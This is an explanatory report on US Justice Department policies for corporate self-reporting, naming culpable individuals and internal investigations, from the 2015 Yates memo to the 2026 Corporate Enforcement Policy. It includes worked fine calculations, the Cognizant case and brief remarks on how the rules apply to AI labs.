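# Naming Individuals, Paying Whistleblowers and Corporate Self-Reporting: US Justice Department Policy and AI Labs

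## How a company earns leniency by reporting its own crime

Prosecutors at the United States Department of Justice (DOJ) decide whether to charge companies and individuals with federal crimes. Since 2016, DOJ has had a published policy that a company can escape prosecution if it reports its own offence, helps prosecutors investigate it and repairs what went wrong. The policy at first covered only foreign bribery and now covers almost every federal corporate crime. Two other policies bear on this one. The Yates memo, which Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates signed in September 2015, made leniency depend on naming the individuals involved. Since August 2024, DOJ's Criminal Division has also offered money to people who bring it information about corporate crime.

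DOJ wrote these rules with bribery, fraud and similar offences in mind. They apply equally to AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, although much of what a lab's researchers might want to report is not a crime. For example, a model that can break into secured networks is dangerous even if no one has used it to do so, but the company that trained it may not have broken any criminal law.

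### Why a company answers for its employees' crimes

US federal law makes it easy to hold a company criminally liable for its employees' crimes. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, a chapter of the handbook for federal prosecutors known as the Justice Manual, sets out the doctrine of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). Under this doctrine, the government must prove that the employee acted within the scope of their duties and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company. In *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories* (1985), a company argued that an employee of its subsidiary had acted out of personal ambition. The appeals court still upheld the conviction, because the employee's advancement depended on the company doing well. A company can be guilty even if it made no money from the crime or the employees acted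 against its express instructions.

So a company with an honest board and a serious compliance programme can still be guilty because of one salesperson. Since it has little defence in court, it mostly has to argue its case to the prosecutor. Under the same Principles, prosecutors have "substantial latitude in determining when, whom, how, and even whether to prosecute", with no presumption for or against charging a company. They weigh eleven factors, including the seriousness of the offence, the complicity of management, the company's record, its compliance programme, whether it reported and cooperated, and the harm a conviction would do to uninvolved employees and shareholders. One factor can override all the others. The Principles are internal guidance and create no legal rights, so a company cannot enforce them in court if it thinks a prosecutor has weighed the factors badly.

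DOJ uses outcomes between convicting a company and taking no action mainly because it is concerned about harm to bystanders. A criminal charge can lead agencies to suspend a company from government contracts or federally funded health programmes, which for some companies is worse than any fine.

The mildest outcome is a declination, a decision not to charge. Prosecutors decline cases for many reasons, such as weak evidence, but a declination under the leniency policy requires the company to give up its profits from the offence and compensate the victims, and DOJ publishes the decision. In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors file no charges as long as the company keeps to a contract for a set time. In a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges but drop them at the end of the term if the company has met its conditions. A company that breaks either agreement can be prosecuted.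 Both normally include a statement of facts that the company has agreed to, and DOJ publishes the agreements except in unusual circumstances. A company that gets none of these outcomes faces a guilty plea or a trial.

### What counts as a voluntary report

On 10 March 2026 the Department of Justice issued the Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP), its first department-wide leniency policy. It covers all federal corporate criminal cases except antitrust, which has a separate and much older leniency programme. The CEP replaced the policies of individual DOJ divisions and of the 93 US Attorneys' Offices, which prosecute federal crimes region by region. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that the Manhattan office had announced its own policy only two weeks earlier, on 24 February, under which a company that reported a financial crime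 could receive a conditional declination letter within two to three weeks.

In Directive 26-12, dated 1 October 2026, the DOJ's recently created National Fraud Enforcement Division told its prosecutors to follow department-wide policy.

The CEP takes its structure, and most of its substance, from a May 2025 policy that bound only the Criminal Division. In that earlier text, the Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, a report counts as a voluntary self-disclosure only if it passes five tests:

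1. The company reports to the right part of DOJ.
2. DOJ does not already know about the misconduct.
3. The company had no existing obligation to disclose the misconduct to DOJ.
4. The report comes before "an imminent threat of disclosure or government investigation".
5. The report comes reasonably promptly after the company learns of the misconduct, and the company has to prove that it did.

The March 2026 policy keeps these tests and loosens the first. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, a good-faith report to one part of DOJ now qualifies even if another part later takes over the case. The policy also makes an exception, with a 120-day limit, for a company whose employee has complained both internally and to DOJ.

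In the simplest case, where the law already requires a company to report the conduct to DOJ, Test 3 means that the report is not voluntary and the company cannot claim a guaranteed declination. Clifford Chance's *DOJ Issues First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) also describes the current rule as barring companies that had a prior legal duty to report the conduct to DOJ.

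Many reporting duties, though, are owed to a regulator, not to prosecutors. Under the CEP's wording, a company that must report to another agency can still make a voluntary disclosure to DOJ. The Justice Manual's general definition is stricter and excludes a company with a "preexisting obligation to disclose, such as pursuant to regulation, contract", or an earlier settlement, without specifying to whom the company owed the disclosure. The CEP's narrower exclusion probably governs because the CEP is later and more specific, but a company cannot be certain that it does.

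A company seeking leniency should not report only to a regulator. Under the March 2026 policy, reports made only to federal regulators, state or local governments, or civil enforcement agencies "generally do not qualify". Prosecutors may make an exception for a report made in good faith, or count it towards cooperation and remediation, but the company has no assurance of either.

DOJ sets no fixed deadline for prompt reporting. Andrews, Lew and colleagues (2026) collect the available guidance in *The Disclosure Calculus*. In 2023 a senior official in DOJ's Fraud Section said that most companies that reported within about six months had met the requirement. Albemarle, a chemicals company, reported about nine months after it obtained evidence of misconduct, and DOJ ruled in 2023 that this was too late. AAR, an aviation company, fell short for a different reason. It came forward before it knew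 that the government was aware of anything, but foreign media had already reported irregularities and an independent source had already alerted DOJ. Both companies cooperated extensively and had their penalties cut by 45%. AAR's case is more unsettling for companies deciding what to do, because they cannot know what DOJ has already heard.

### Cooperation, remediation and aggravating circumstances

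Besides making a qualifying report, the company must cooperate fully and remediate, which is DOJ's word for repairing what went wrong. DOJ treats reporting and cooperation separately. A company can report and then cooperate badly, and one that never reported can still earn cooperation credit, meaning leniency for helping the investigation.

The March 2026 policy largely keeps the May 2025 policy's account of cooperation, under which a company starts with no credit and must earn it. The company must disclose all relevant, non-privileged facts it knows, including those about every individual involved, and attribute them to specific sources instead of giving a general narrative. It must preserve and produce documents, including those held overseas, and make employees available for interview. It must also volunteer facts that prosecutors have not asked for and tell them where to find evidence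 held by others. It does not have to waive attorney-client privilege. Since March 2026, prosecutors must consider a company's size, sophistication and finances when they assess its cooperation, which should help small firms.

Remediation means finding the root cause of the misconduct and fixing it. DOJ expects a functioning compliance programme, discipline for the people responsible (including supervisors who failed in oversight) and proper retention of business records, with controls on messaging apps that delete messages.

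A company that meets every other requirement can still lose its claim to a declination because of aggravating circumstances. These are the nature and seriousness of the offence, how egregious or widespread the misconduct was, how severe the harm was, and the company's criminal record. DOJ broadened the criminal record factor in March 2026. Under the 2025 policy, a criminal judgment or settlement counted only if it came from the previous five years and concerned similar misconduct. Now any criminal judgment or settlement from the past five years counts, and so does an older one for similar misconduct. Prosecutors may still decline the case after weighing these circumstances against the company's good behaviour, but they don't have to.

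General Cable's case, from the first year of the leniency programme, illustrates the effect. The company reported foreign bribery on time, cooperated fully and remediated extensively. But certain high-level executives had knowingly failed to put controls on payments to third parties, illegal payments had followed in at least five countries over ten years, and the company had profited by more than $50 million. Prosecutors gave it a non-prosecution agreement and took 50% off the bottom of the fine range, leaving a $20 million penalty. Earlier versions of the policy listed executive involvement and large profits as separate aggravating factors. The May 2025 list dropped both, although a prosecutor could presumably still consider them under "seriousness" or "pervasiveness".

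### Three levels of leniency

If a company meets all the conditions and there are no aggravating circumstances, DOJ "will decline to prosecute". From January 2023 until May 2025, the Criminal Division offered only a presumption that it would decline. For companies with aggravating circumstances, even that depended on "immediate" disclosure and "extraordinary" cooperation, terms the division did not define. Andrews and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies on self-reporting, see the change as a real gain in predictability.

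The middle level is for what lawyers call near misses. The Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, a summary updated in July 2026, confirms that these companies get a non-prosecution agreement of fewer than three years, no independent compliance monitor (an outsider who checks on the company's reforms), and a fine 50% to 75% below the low end of the federal Sentencing Guidelines range. A company qualifies if it cooperated fully and remediated, and missed the declination solely because its good-faith report didn't meet the definition of a voluntary self-disclosure or because of aggravating circumstances. If those circumstances are multiple or especially egregious, it can lose the promise of a non-prosecution agreement.

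McDermott's *DOJ incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy* lists the ways a report can fall short and still earn this treatment: DOJ already knew, the company took too long, or the company already had to report. A company can therefore benefit substantially from a report the law requires, even though that report cannot guarantee a declination.

For all other companies, including one that did not report itself and cooperated only after DOJ approached it, prosecutors have discretion over the form of the resolution, its length, its obligations and the fine. DOJ's summary page gives no limit on the fine discount for these companies, but Cleary Gottlieb and Clifford Chance both put it at 50%, the same cap as in the May 2025 text. For companies that cooperate fully and remediate, that text sets a presumption that the discount comes off the low end of the fine range.

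The smallest discount for a near-miss company is now 50%, the same as the largest discount for a silent company. Until March 2026 the near-miss discount was a flat 75%, well above what a silent company could get. A near-miss company still has the promise of a short agreement without a monitor, and in practice it probably still gets a larger discount, because prosecutors have been sparing with the top discount for companies that did not report in time. Andrews and colleagues point out that no such company received the full 50% in a foreign bribery settlement under the 2023 policy.

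Under the March 2026 policy, prosecutors should also tell a company "as soon as practicable" whether it qualifies for the higher levels of leniency. That shortens the wait, but the company still gets its answer only after it has confessed.

### What a report is worth in money

The discounts apply to a range that comes from the US Sentencing Guidelines, the advisory rules federal judges use when they set punishments. For a company, the calculation starts from a base fine, which is generally the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table graded by the seriousness of the offence, the company's gain, or the loss it caused. Next comes a culpability score. It starts at five, rises for things like the involvement of senior managers or obstruction of justice, and falls for an effective compliance programme or for cooperation. The score fixes a lowest and a highest multiplier for the base fine.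 For scores from 1 to 10 the pattern is simple:

lowest fine = base fine × score ÷ 5

highest fine = twice the lowest fine

A company with a base fine of $50 million and a score of 8 has multipliers of 1.6 and 3.2, so its range is $80 million to $160 million. If it cooperates fully and accepts responsibility, it loses 2 points, and its new score of 6 lowers the range to $60 million to $120 million. If it also reported the offence promptly and before any imminent threat of discovery, it loses 5 points in all, and its score of 3 lowers the range to $30 million to $60 million.

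The CEP's discount then comes off the low end of whichever range applies, so a timely report can help the company twice. The table assumes that every company that cooperates also remediates.

| What the company does | Score | Guidelines range | Fine after the CEP discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reports nor cooperates | 8 | $80–160 million | No discount |
| Never reports, but cooperates fully once caught | 6 | $60–120 million | $30 million or more |
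| Reports in good faith but too late, then cooperates | 6 | $60–120 million | $15–30 million |
| Reports in time and cooperates, but with aggravating circumstances | 3 | $30–60 million | $7.5–15 million |
| Reports in time and cooperates, no aggravating circumstances | 3 | $30–60 million | None (declination) |

A company that promptly makes a report the law already required should get the same figures as in the fourth row, because the five-point reduction in the Guidelines depends on when the company reports, not on whether it had to.

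A declination still costs the company money. If the $50 million base fine in this example equals the company's profit from the crime, the company in the last row must hand over that amount. It also pays for its own investigation and for cooperating with DOJ's, and it risks lawsuits once DOJ publishes the declination. The silent company in the second row pays its $30 million only if DOJ discovers the crime.

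### The policies from 2015 to 2026

- 9 September 2015: the Yates memo makes naming all the individuals involved a condition of any cooperation credit.
- 5 April 2016: the Criminal Division starts a pilot programme for foreign bribery cases, the first formal terms for companies that report their own foreign bribery.
- November 2017: DOJ makes the pilot permanent.
- 15 September 2022: the Monaco memo, from Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco, requires prompt disclosure of evidence about individuals and orders every DOJ component that prosecutes companies to publish a self-disclosure policy.
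- January 2023: the Criminal Division raises its maximum discounts to 75% for companies that report and 50% for those that do not.
- 22 February 2023: the US Attorneys' Offices adopt a common self-disclosure policy.
- August 2024: the Criminal Division begins its whistleblower awards pilot and adds the 120-day exception.
- 12 May 2025: the Criminal Division replaces the presumption of a declination with a promise.
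- 10 March 2026: DOJ issues the department-wide CEP.
- 1 October 2026: the National Fraud Enforcement Division issues Directive 26-12.

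## The demand that companies name the individuals involved

A company that withholds the name of anyone involved in the crime gets no credit for cooperating with prosecutors. DOJ adopted this rule in September 2015, narrowed it in 2018 and restored it in 2021. It still applies to any company seeking leniency under the Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP).

### The Yates memo's six steps

*Individual Accountability for Corporate Wrongdoing* (Yates, 2015) gave DOJ's lawyers six instructions for investigating companies. The instructions covered both criminal cases and civil cases, in which the government sues for money.

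1. A company gets cooperation credit only if it gives DOJ all relevant facts about the individuals involved in the misconduct.
2. Criminal and civil investigations focus on individuals from the start.
3. Prosecutors and civil lawyers keep in routine contact, so that if one side can't bring a case against a person, the other can consider it.
4. A settlement with a company does not protect any individual from liability. DOJ lawyers may make exceptions in extraordinary circumstances, with a senior official's written approval, or under an approved policy such as the antitrust leniency programme.
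5. DOJ does not settle with a company without a clear plan for resolving the cases against individuals before the legal time limit runs out. Lawyers who decide not to pursue the people responsible must record their reasons and get a senior official to approve them.
6. Civil lawyers look beyond a person's ability to pay when they decide whether to sue. They also weigh the seriousness of the misconduct and the strength of the evidence.

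Yates acknowledged that only some of this was new. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2016) judged some of the changes significant but not drastic, and thought the other steps were things good prosecutors already did, now put in writing.

To be eligible for any credit, a company must identify everyone "involved in or responsible for the misconduct", whatever their position or seniority, and hand over all the facts. The amount of credit then depends on older considerations, such as how quickly the company cooperated and how thorough its internal investigation was.

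Suppose a salesperson bribes a foreign official. A regional manager approves the payment, a finance clerk records it as a consultancy fee, and an assistant books the trip on which the salesperson hands over the money. The Yates memo, read literally, requires the company to name all four, even if it believes the clerk and assistant suspected nothing.

DOJ treats a company that "declines to learn" the facts about individuals the same as one that knows the facts and withholds them. Prosecutors give the company no credit for cooperation when deciding whether to charge it, and if they do, they don't support a cooperation-related reduction at sentencing. Without this provision, a company could investigate far enough to describe the scheme, stop before it learned who had ordered it, and still receive credit.

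Yates took part of this from the US Sentencing Guidelines. Under their commentary, a "prime test" of whether a company had disclosed everything was already whether its information was sufficient to identify the people responsible. The Guidelines applied that test to sentence reductions, but Yates made it a condition of all cooperation credit.

She also told DOJ's lawyers to investigate individuals themselves before, during and after the company's cooperation, and to check that the company had not played down anyone's role. If they settled before the company had finished supplying information, the agreement should require the company to continue and state the penalties for not doing so.

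### Why DOJ wants names

To convict a person, prosecutors generally have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the necessary knowledge and criminal intent. Yates wrote that this is difficult in large companies, where responsibility is diffuse and people at several levels make decisions. It is hardest with senior executives, who may be far from the daily activity in which the crime takes place. Investigators often have to reconstruct events from company documents, which can number in the millions and which legal restrictions can make inaccessible.

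Diffuse responsibility protects a company much less than it protects the individuals in it. The Department of Justice (DOJ) notes in the Justice Manual that it may not matter legally which of several executives approved a crime, since approval by any one of them could be enough to charge the company. In the bribery example, prosecutors might be able to prove that one of the three managers approved the payment, but not which one. They could then convict the company but none of the managers. The company can find out who approved the payment much more easily than prosecutors can, because it can search its own records and question its own staff, so DOJ makes that work a condition of leniency.

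Names also help investigators identify other people involved. Yates argued that if investigators focus on individuals from the start, people who know about the misconduct are more likely to cooperate and give evidence against those above them. Prosecutors may have no interest in charging the finance clerk, but the clerk may know who told the salesperson to pay.

The broader case for the rule is deterrence. The company pays the fine, and by then a manager who approved a bribe may have moved to another employer. A manager who expects the company to name them has more to lose. Yates put deterrence first among her reasons for pursuing individuals. In a speech the next day, she added that nobody should believe a crime will go unpunished because someone committed it on behalf of a corporation (quoted in Ropes & Gray, *DOJ Issues Guidance on Individual Accountability for Corporate Misconduct*, 2015).

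Fairness is another argument for naming individuals, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein accepted it even though he narrowed the rule. In *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Delivers Remarks*, a speech of November 2018, he said that corporate cases often penalise innocent employees and shareholders without effectively punishing the people who made the corrupt decisions. He called identifying and punishing those people the most effective deterrent to corporate crime. Neither he nor Yates offered data on the size of that effect, and deterrence is a much clearer reason to name the people who made the decisions than to name the assistant who booked the trip.

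### The 2018 narrowing to people substantially involved

In the same speech, on 29 November 2018, Rosenstein announced a narrower rule for criminal cases, under which companies would have to identify only the individuals "substantially involved in or responsible for" the crime. The law firm Kramer Levin noted in *DOJ Announces More Lenient Corporate Cooperation Policy* (2018) that the revision added a single word to the sentence in the Manual.

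The change followed a review that DOJ had begun the year before, with suggestions from its own lawyers, law enforcement agents and the private sector. Rosenstein said that he had first thought the Yates rule seemed like a great idea. He changed his mind because of cases in which the government alleges that many employees' routine work formed part of an illegal scheme. If a company overbilled a government programme for ten years, for instance, hundreds of people may have processed the bills. Under the 2015 wording, the company would have to pay to identify them all and establish what each one did, although prosecutors would never charge most of them.

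The rule also slowed settlements. A company and the government might both want to end a case while still disagreeing about how far the misconduct had spread. Because the rule required the company to name everyone involved, they had to resolve that disagreement before they could settle.

Rosenstein then disclosed that DOJ had not strictly enforced the rule in some cases, because doing so would have impeded settlements and wasted resources. This is good evidence that the critics had identified a real problem. It also suggests that the rule was less burdensome in practice than as written, at least when prosecutors were willing to overlook it, though companies could not count on this when deciding whether to cooperate.

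The 2018 policy addressed these complaints. It limited the list of names a company had to provide, and Rosenstein said investigations should not wait for information about people whose involvement was minor and whom prosecutors were unlikely to charge. A company that did not try in good faith to identify everyone substantially involved would still get no credit.

He went further in civil cases, where the government's main aim is to recover money. There he replaced the all-or-nothing rule with a scale:

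- To earn any credit, a company had to identify all wrongdoing by senior officials, including members of senior management and the board.
- To earn the maximum, it had to identify every person substantially involved in or responsible for the misconduct.
- In between, DOJ's lawyers could give partial credit for cooperation that had meaningfully helped them.

Rosenstein's example was a company that voluntarily discloses a fraud on the government and gives valuable help, but does not want to pay for a costly search for every employee who might in theory be liable. Under the Yates memo, the company would have earned no credit for this help. Rosenstein also reversed much of what Yates had told civil lawyers in her fourth and sixth steps. With a supervisor's approval, they could again release individuals from liability as part of a company's settlement and consider whether a person could pay.

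### The return to everyone involved in 2021

The weakness of the 2018 rule was that the company made the first decision about whose involvement was substantial. In the bribery example, the salesperson and the manager clearly qualify, unlike the assistant, but the clerk is harder to classify. A clerk who knowingly disguised the bribe in the accounts was substantially involved, but the company might prefer to believe that the clerk was only following instructions, especially if they came from someone it wanted to protect.

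On 28 October 2021 Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco restored the requirement that companies identify everyone involved, regardless of position, status or seniority (Monaco 2021, *Speech by Deputy Attorney General Monaco on Corporate Criminal Enforcement*). She said Rosenstein's distinction was confusing in practice and left companies too much discretion over whom to disclose. She added that people on the periphery could also have important information, and that DOJ's investigators were often better placed than the company's lawyers to judge how culpable someone was, including someone the company regarded as a minor figure.

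Monaco anticipated the objection that prosecutors would now unfairly pursue minor participants. She replied that asking for information does not change the principles they use to decide whom to charge. That is a reasonable answer about charging, but it does little to help the clerk, who may still need a lawyer and have to explain themselves to federal investigators before anyone decides they did nothing wrong.

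She did not address Rosenstein's other complaint, that identifying hundreds of marginal participants is expensive and delays settlements. A narrower rule does save money, but her strongest point was probably that it lets the company, which has an interest in the outcome, decide which witnesses prosecutors hear about. However, prosecutors could have asked for the names of peripheral witnesses when they needed them, without requiring every name in every case as a condition of any credit.

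### The Monaco memo of September 2022

The 2021 change settled whom a company must name, and *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* (Monaco, 2022) addressed when it must name them. Information about individuals becomes less useful over time because evidence disappears and the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing charges, may pass. If a company spends three years perfecting its report, prosecutors may no longer be able to charge anyone.

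The memo therefore requires a company to disclose all relevant, non-privileged facts about individual misconduct to receive any credit. To receive full credit, the company must produce those facts in time for prosecutors to investigate effectively and seek charges. A company that finds significant facts and delays disclosing them risks its eligibility for credit, and prosecutors must reduce or eliminate the credit if they find that the delay was undue or intentional.

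Monaco also told companies to hand over evidence about individuals first, including those individuals' communications from the period of the misconduct. If prosecutors haven't specified what they want, the company should assume that this evidence is their priority. In every corporate settlement, prosecutors must now specifically assess whether the company told them promptly about important information or held it until the delay had hampered the investigation.

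The memo also put pressure on prosecutors. Yates had asked for a plan for the cases against individuals before DOJ settled with a company. Monaco told prosecutors to try to finish investigating individuals and bring any charges before the corporate settlement or at the same time. If prosecutors want to settle with the company first, a supervising US Attorney or Assistant Attorney General must approve both the settlement and a memorandum that covers everyone who might be culpable and includes a plan for the remaining work. Prosecutors also cannot leave a suspect to another country's courts without first deciding, on the facts of the case, that effective prosecution there is significantly likely.

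Much of the rest of the memo is about compliance programmes, the systems companies use to prevent and detect crime. Three of its instructions affect whether individuals bear the cost of misconduct and whether evidence about them comes out.

The first concerns pay. Monaco told prosecutors to consider whether a company's pay arrangements allow it to penalise current and former employees, executives and directors whose actions, or failures of supervision, contributed to a crime. A company can do this through clawbacks, which are contract terms that let it recover money it has already paid, or by holding part of a person's pay in escrow. Prosecutors should also check whether the company has used such terms after discovering misconduct, because unenforced clawbacks don't deter it. They should give weight to rewards too, such as bonuses that depend partly on compliance.

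Monaco tried to address the same fairness problem that Rosenstein had described. She asked the Criminal Division to work out how to shift the burden of corporate penalties from shareholders, who often had no role in the misconduct, to the people more directly responsible. The Justice Department's general charging factors now reflect this idea, since prosecutors weighing a company's remedial actions consider whether it has used financial measures to punish wrongdoing.

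Under the second instruction, prosecutors should consider whether a company uses, or has used, non-disclosure or non-disparagement terms in pay, severance or other financial arrangements "so as to inhibit the public disclosure of criminal misconduct". The memo does not ban such agreements, but a company that has used them to conceal crimes can expect prosecutors to think less of its compliance programme, which may mean worse settlement terms. This also applies to AI labs, but only where the agreements suppress information about crimes. The wording does not cover an agreement that stops a researcher from discussing a dangerous but lawful model.

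The third concerns phones. The proof of what someone knew is often in their messages, and employees increasingly send work messages from personal devices or through apps that delete them. Prosecutors should ask whether a company seeking cooperation credit has policies that will let it collect those messages and give them to the government.

### The May 2025 memo and the 2026 policy

The change of administration in January 2025 meant that DOJ might drop much of this. On 12 May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, issued a memo on white-collar crime that applied only to the division's lawyers. Cruz Melendez, DiCanio and colleagues' *In a New Memo, DOJ Outlines White Collar Crime Focus Areas* (2025) concludes that DOJ would focus on fraud committed by individuals, alongside ten priority areas. The law firm Goodwin (2025) reads the memo as restating a commitment to prosecute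 both individuals and companies. The memo also warns to "avoid overreach that punishes risk-taking and hinders innovation", as quoted in *DOJ Announces New Corporate and White Collar Enforcement Policies and Priorities* by another law firm, Paul, Weiss, and this reads as a concession to business.

The Justice Department's Criminal Division revised its leniency policy on the same day but kept in full the demand that companies name the individuals involved. The demand also covers people outside the company, such as customers, competitors and agents.

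The 2025 revision increased how much a company loses by withholding a name. The company now gives up a promised declination, which is worth more than what the division offered before. It also loses the fallback of near-miss treatment, which requires full cooperation too. So a company that reports its crime promptly but shields one executive drops to the lowest level of leniency, where it probably does worse than a company that never reported but named everyone once DOJ approached it.

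The CEP of March 2026 kept these terms. GIR's *DOJ adopts single self-disclosure policy, overrules other offices and units* quotes a former Fraud Section official who called it essentially the Criminal Division's policy "word for word". That is a slight exaggeration, because the fine discounts and the treatment of past offences changed, but it is accurate for the terms on individuals. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) finds that a company seeking full credit must still provide all relevant facts about the people involved.

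In the Department of Justice's announcement, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said the department rewards companies with leniency for coming forward "so that we may hold accountable the individual wrongdoers". Yates's reasoning was similar, but her memo relied on the threat of losing credit, while Blanche's policy puts more weight on what companies can gain.

DOJ first applied the policy on 19 March 2026, when it declined to prosecute Balt, a French medical device company, over foreign bribery. DOJ's *Justice Department Resolves Foreign Bribery Investigation* lists among its reasons that Balt had supplied all known relevant facts and information about the individuals involved. Compliance Podcast Network's *Balt and the New DOJ CEP* reports that Balt gave up $1.2 million, while DOJ indicted two people on bribery and money laundering charges. The third declination under the policy went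 to a company called Campus Eye. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that DOJ again pursued separate charges against an individual, on overlapping allegations.

### What a self-reporting company must say about individuals today

A company does not need a complete list of names when it first reports. DOJ encourages companies to come forward before they have finished investigating, and Balt did so while its internal investigation was still under way. DOJ then expects the company to send updates as it learns more and to name each new person it identifies.

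A cooperating company must identify to DOJ each person involved in the misconduct, whether or not they work for the company, and share all the non-privileged facts it knows about their part in it. As with the rest of its cooperation, the company must identify the source of each fact, produce the relevant documents and, where it can, make the person available for interview. Individuals still have their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves.

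The company doesn't have to hand over its lawyers' notes or their views on who is guilty. But under the Department of Justice's Principles, it must disclose the facts, including those its lawyers learned from interviewing employees. Attorney-client privilege does not cover communications made to further a crime. If the company or an employee argues in defence that a lawyer approved the conduct, prosecutors may ask to see that advice.

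DOJ repeatedly describes internal investigations as optional for companies and says that it will not direct them. Yet a company that declines to learn who was involved gets no credit. A company with more than a handful of employees can rarely name everyone involved without investigating, so one that wants credit will usually have to investigate.

A company can still earn credit under the Principles if, despite good-faith efforts, it cannot identify everyone involved because an employee refuses to talk or a foreign privacy law blocks access to records. It has to explain the obstacle to prosecutors and look for lawful ways around it. Under the May 2025 text, a company that says it cannot afford to cooperate more fully must support the claim with facts. These provisions ease the cost problem that Rosenstein described, but none of them allows a company to leave someone out because their role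 was small.

A company may also be tempted to blame a junior employee unfairly to spare an executive. Yates told prosecutors to check that companies had not minimised anyone's role, and the current Principles add that prosecutors should check for exaggeration and other misrepresentation. The Principles also state that a company should not escape liability merely by offering up its directors, officers or employees. A company that names everyone may still be charged if its crime was serious enough. Refusing to name anyone costs a company its credit but does not automatically lead to an indictment.

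The duty can continue after a settlement. If prosecutors still need help with individual cases, the agreement should require the company to keep providing information and set penalties for failing to do so. For this continuing duty, the Principles still refer to people "substantially involved in or responsible for the misconduct", wording that Monaco rejected in 2021 and that is probably left over from the 2018 revision. Read literally, the Principles require a company to identify everyone involved to earn credit, but may let it agree to a narrower duty once it has settled.

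## What the demand does to internal investigations

A company usually hires an outside law firm to find the names that prosecutors want. The lawyers collect documents and question employees, and the company passes the lawyers' findings to prosecutors. Employees therefore have to help with an investigation that may end with the company reporting them.

Cognizant, a technology services company in New Jersey, went through this process. The public record is unusually full because two of the executives Cognizant reported spent years in court trying to find out what it had told prosecutors. According to the trial judge, Kevin McNulty (2023), in *United States of America v. Gordon Coburn and Steven Schwartz*, the process began in early 2016, when Cognizant hired the law firm DLA Piper to look into claims that people had paid bribes on its behalf to renew operating licences in India.

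### Preserving documents

The lawyers' first job is to preserve evidence. They tell employees to keep anything relevant, an instruction known as a litigation hold, and search company email accounts and laptops. At an AI lab, they would also want research records.

The best evidence against an employee may be the employee's own notes. Investigators found notes on the laptop of Steven Schwartz, Cognizant's chief legal officer, and Cognizant gave them to DOJ within days of the discovery. The notes were from an April 2014 conference call on which the participants appear to have discussed a bribe. Cognizant later had the laptop examined for deleted files, and it asked Schwartz for medical records to support his statement that a health problem had kept him from remembering the notes.

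Companies have much less power over private accounts. Thomas Hanusik, a defence lawyer quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White Collar* (2017), points out that companies cannot issue subpoenas and that people involved in misconduct often use outside email. Cognizant gave prosecutors its employees' personal email addresses when asked, and the government sent preservation notices to internet providers.

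### The interview and the Upjohn warning

The constitutional right not to incriminate oneself restrains the government, not private employers. Under Cognizant's code of conduct, employees could lose their jobs for failing to cooperate with an internal investigation, a policy Schwartz himself had enforced.

In *Uncle Sam Wants You*, a critique of the Yates memo, the defence lawyer David Gerger argues that a company's power over its employees makes it very different from an ordinary informant. Yates had compared a cooperating company to a low-level conspirator who gives evidence against a cartel boss. Gerger replies that the conspirator can't force the boss to answer questions, whereas a company can tell its employees to talk or leave.

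Before interviewing an employee, the company's lawyer should give an Upjohn warning, which explains that the lawyer represents the company and not the employee. Attorney-client privilege covers the conversation, but it belongs to the company, which can tell prosecutors what the employee said without the employee's permission.

The name comes from *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, had questioned its managers about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. The Supreme Court ruled that privilege could protect what employees told the company's lawyers, even if those employees did not run the company. The warning tells employees that the privilege belongs to the company, not to them. It also helps the company, because an employee who never heard it might later claim that the lawyer represented them too and try to block disclosure.

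Lawyers usually tell employees that the company *may* share the conversation. That understates the risk when the company is seeking leniency, because it then cannot withhold facts about the people involved. An employee with something to hide is often better off staying silent until they have their own lawyer, but they can be fired for it.

On 20 August 2016 a Cognizant vice president in India told DLA Piper that Schwartz and the company's president, Gordon Coburn, had authorised a $2.5 million payment to officials for a planning permit in Chennai. The company immediately removed both men from any role in the investigation and insisted that they sit for interviews, which DLA Piper conducted before the end of the month. Coburn had no lawyer with him. Schwartz could bring one, but the lawyer could not take notes or ask questions.

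Cognizant reported itself to DOJ at the start of September and asked to join its leniency pilot for foreign bribery cases. By 20 September its public relations firm had drafted a press release announcing that both executives had been fired. The chief executive and DLA Piper's lead lawyer testified that the draft was only a contingency plan, and the judge believed them. On 23 September DLA Piper interviewed Schwartz again and asked him about "willful blindness", a criminal law term for deliberately avoiding knowledge of a crime. DOJ received a summary of the interview that included some of the questions and answers word for word.

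Coburn resigned before his second interview. Schwartz resigned after the company told him that he would have to sit for a third interview if he wanted any hope of keeping his job. Cognizant later cited these resignations as results of following DOJ policy when it asked DOJ not to prosecute it. It also took credit for not immediately firing the two men and other key witnesses, since firing them would probably have made it impossible for prosecutors to speak to them.

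Hanusik expected that some employees would refuse to speak to company investigators because of the Yates memo. If they did, the demand for names could leave a company knowing less. He also worried about companies that learn of a problem from a subpoena or a whistleblower. They start with few facts, and fear of losing credit may lead them to report an employee before they understand what that person did.

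### What the company hands over

Suppose the finance clerk in the earlier bribery example tells the company's lawyer that the regional manager ordered the false entry. The company can withhold the lawyer's memo of the conversation, but it must tell DOJ about the order and name the clerk as the source. This distinction between privileged communications and the underlying facts also comes from *Upjohn*.

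The distinction between facts and privileged communications is clear in principle but hard to apply. If the company knows about the order only because the clerk described it in a privileged interview, disclosing the order reveals most of what the clerk said. A general account of events that named no witnesses would protect the privilege better, but it would not satisfy DOJ.

According to the law firm Buchalter (2022), DOJ memos from 1999 and 2003 let prosecutors weigh a company's willingness to waive privilege when deciding whether to charge it. Defence lawyers objected fiercely, and DOJ no longer requires a waiver. Companies can still lose privilege by accident, because any voluntary disclosure to a potential adversary can destroy it.

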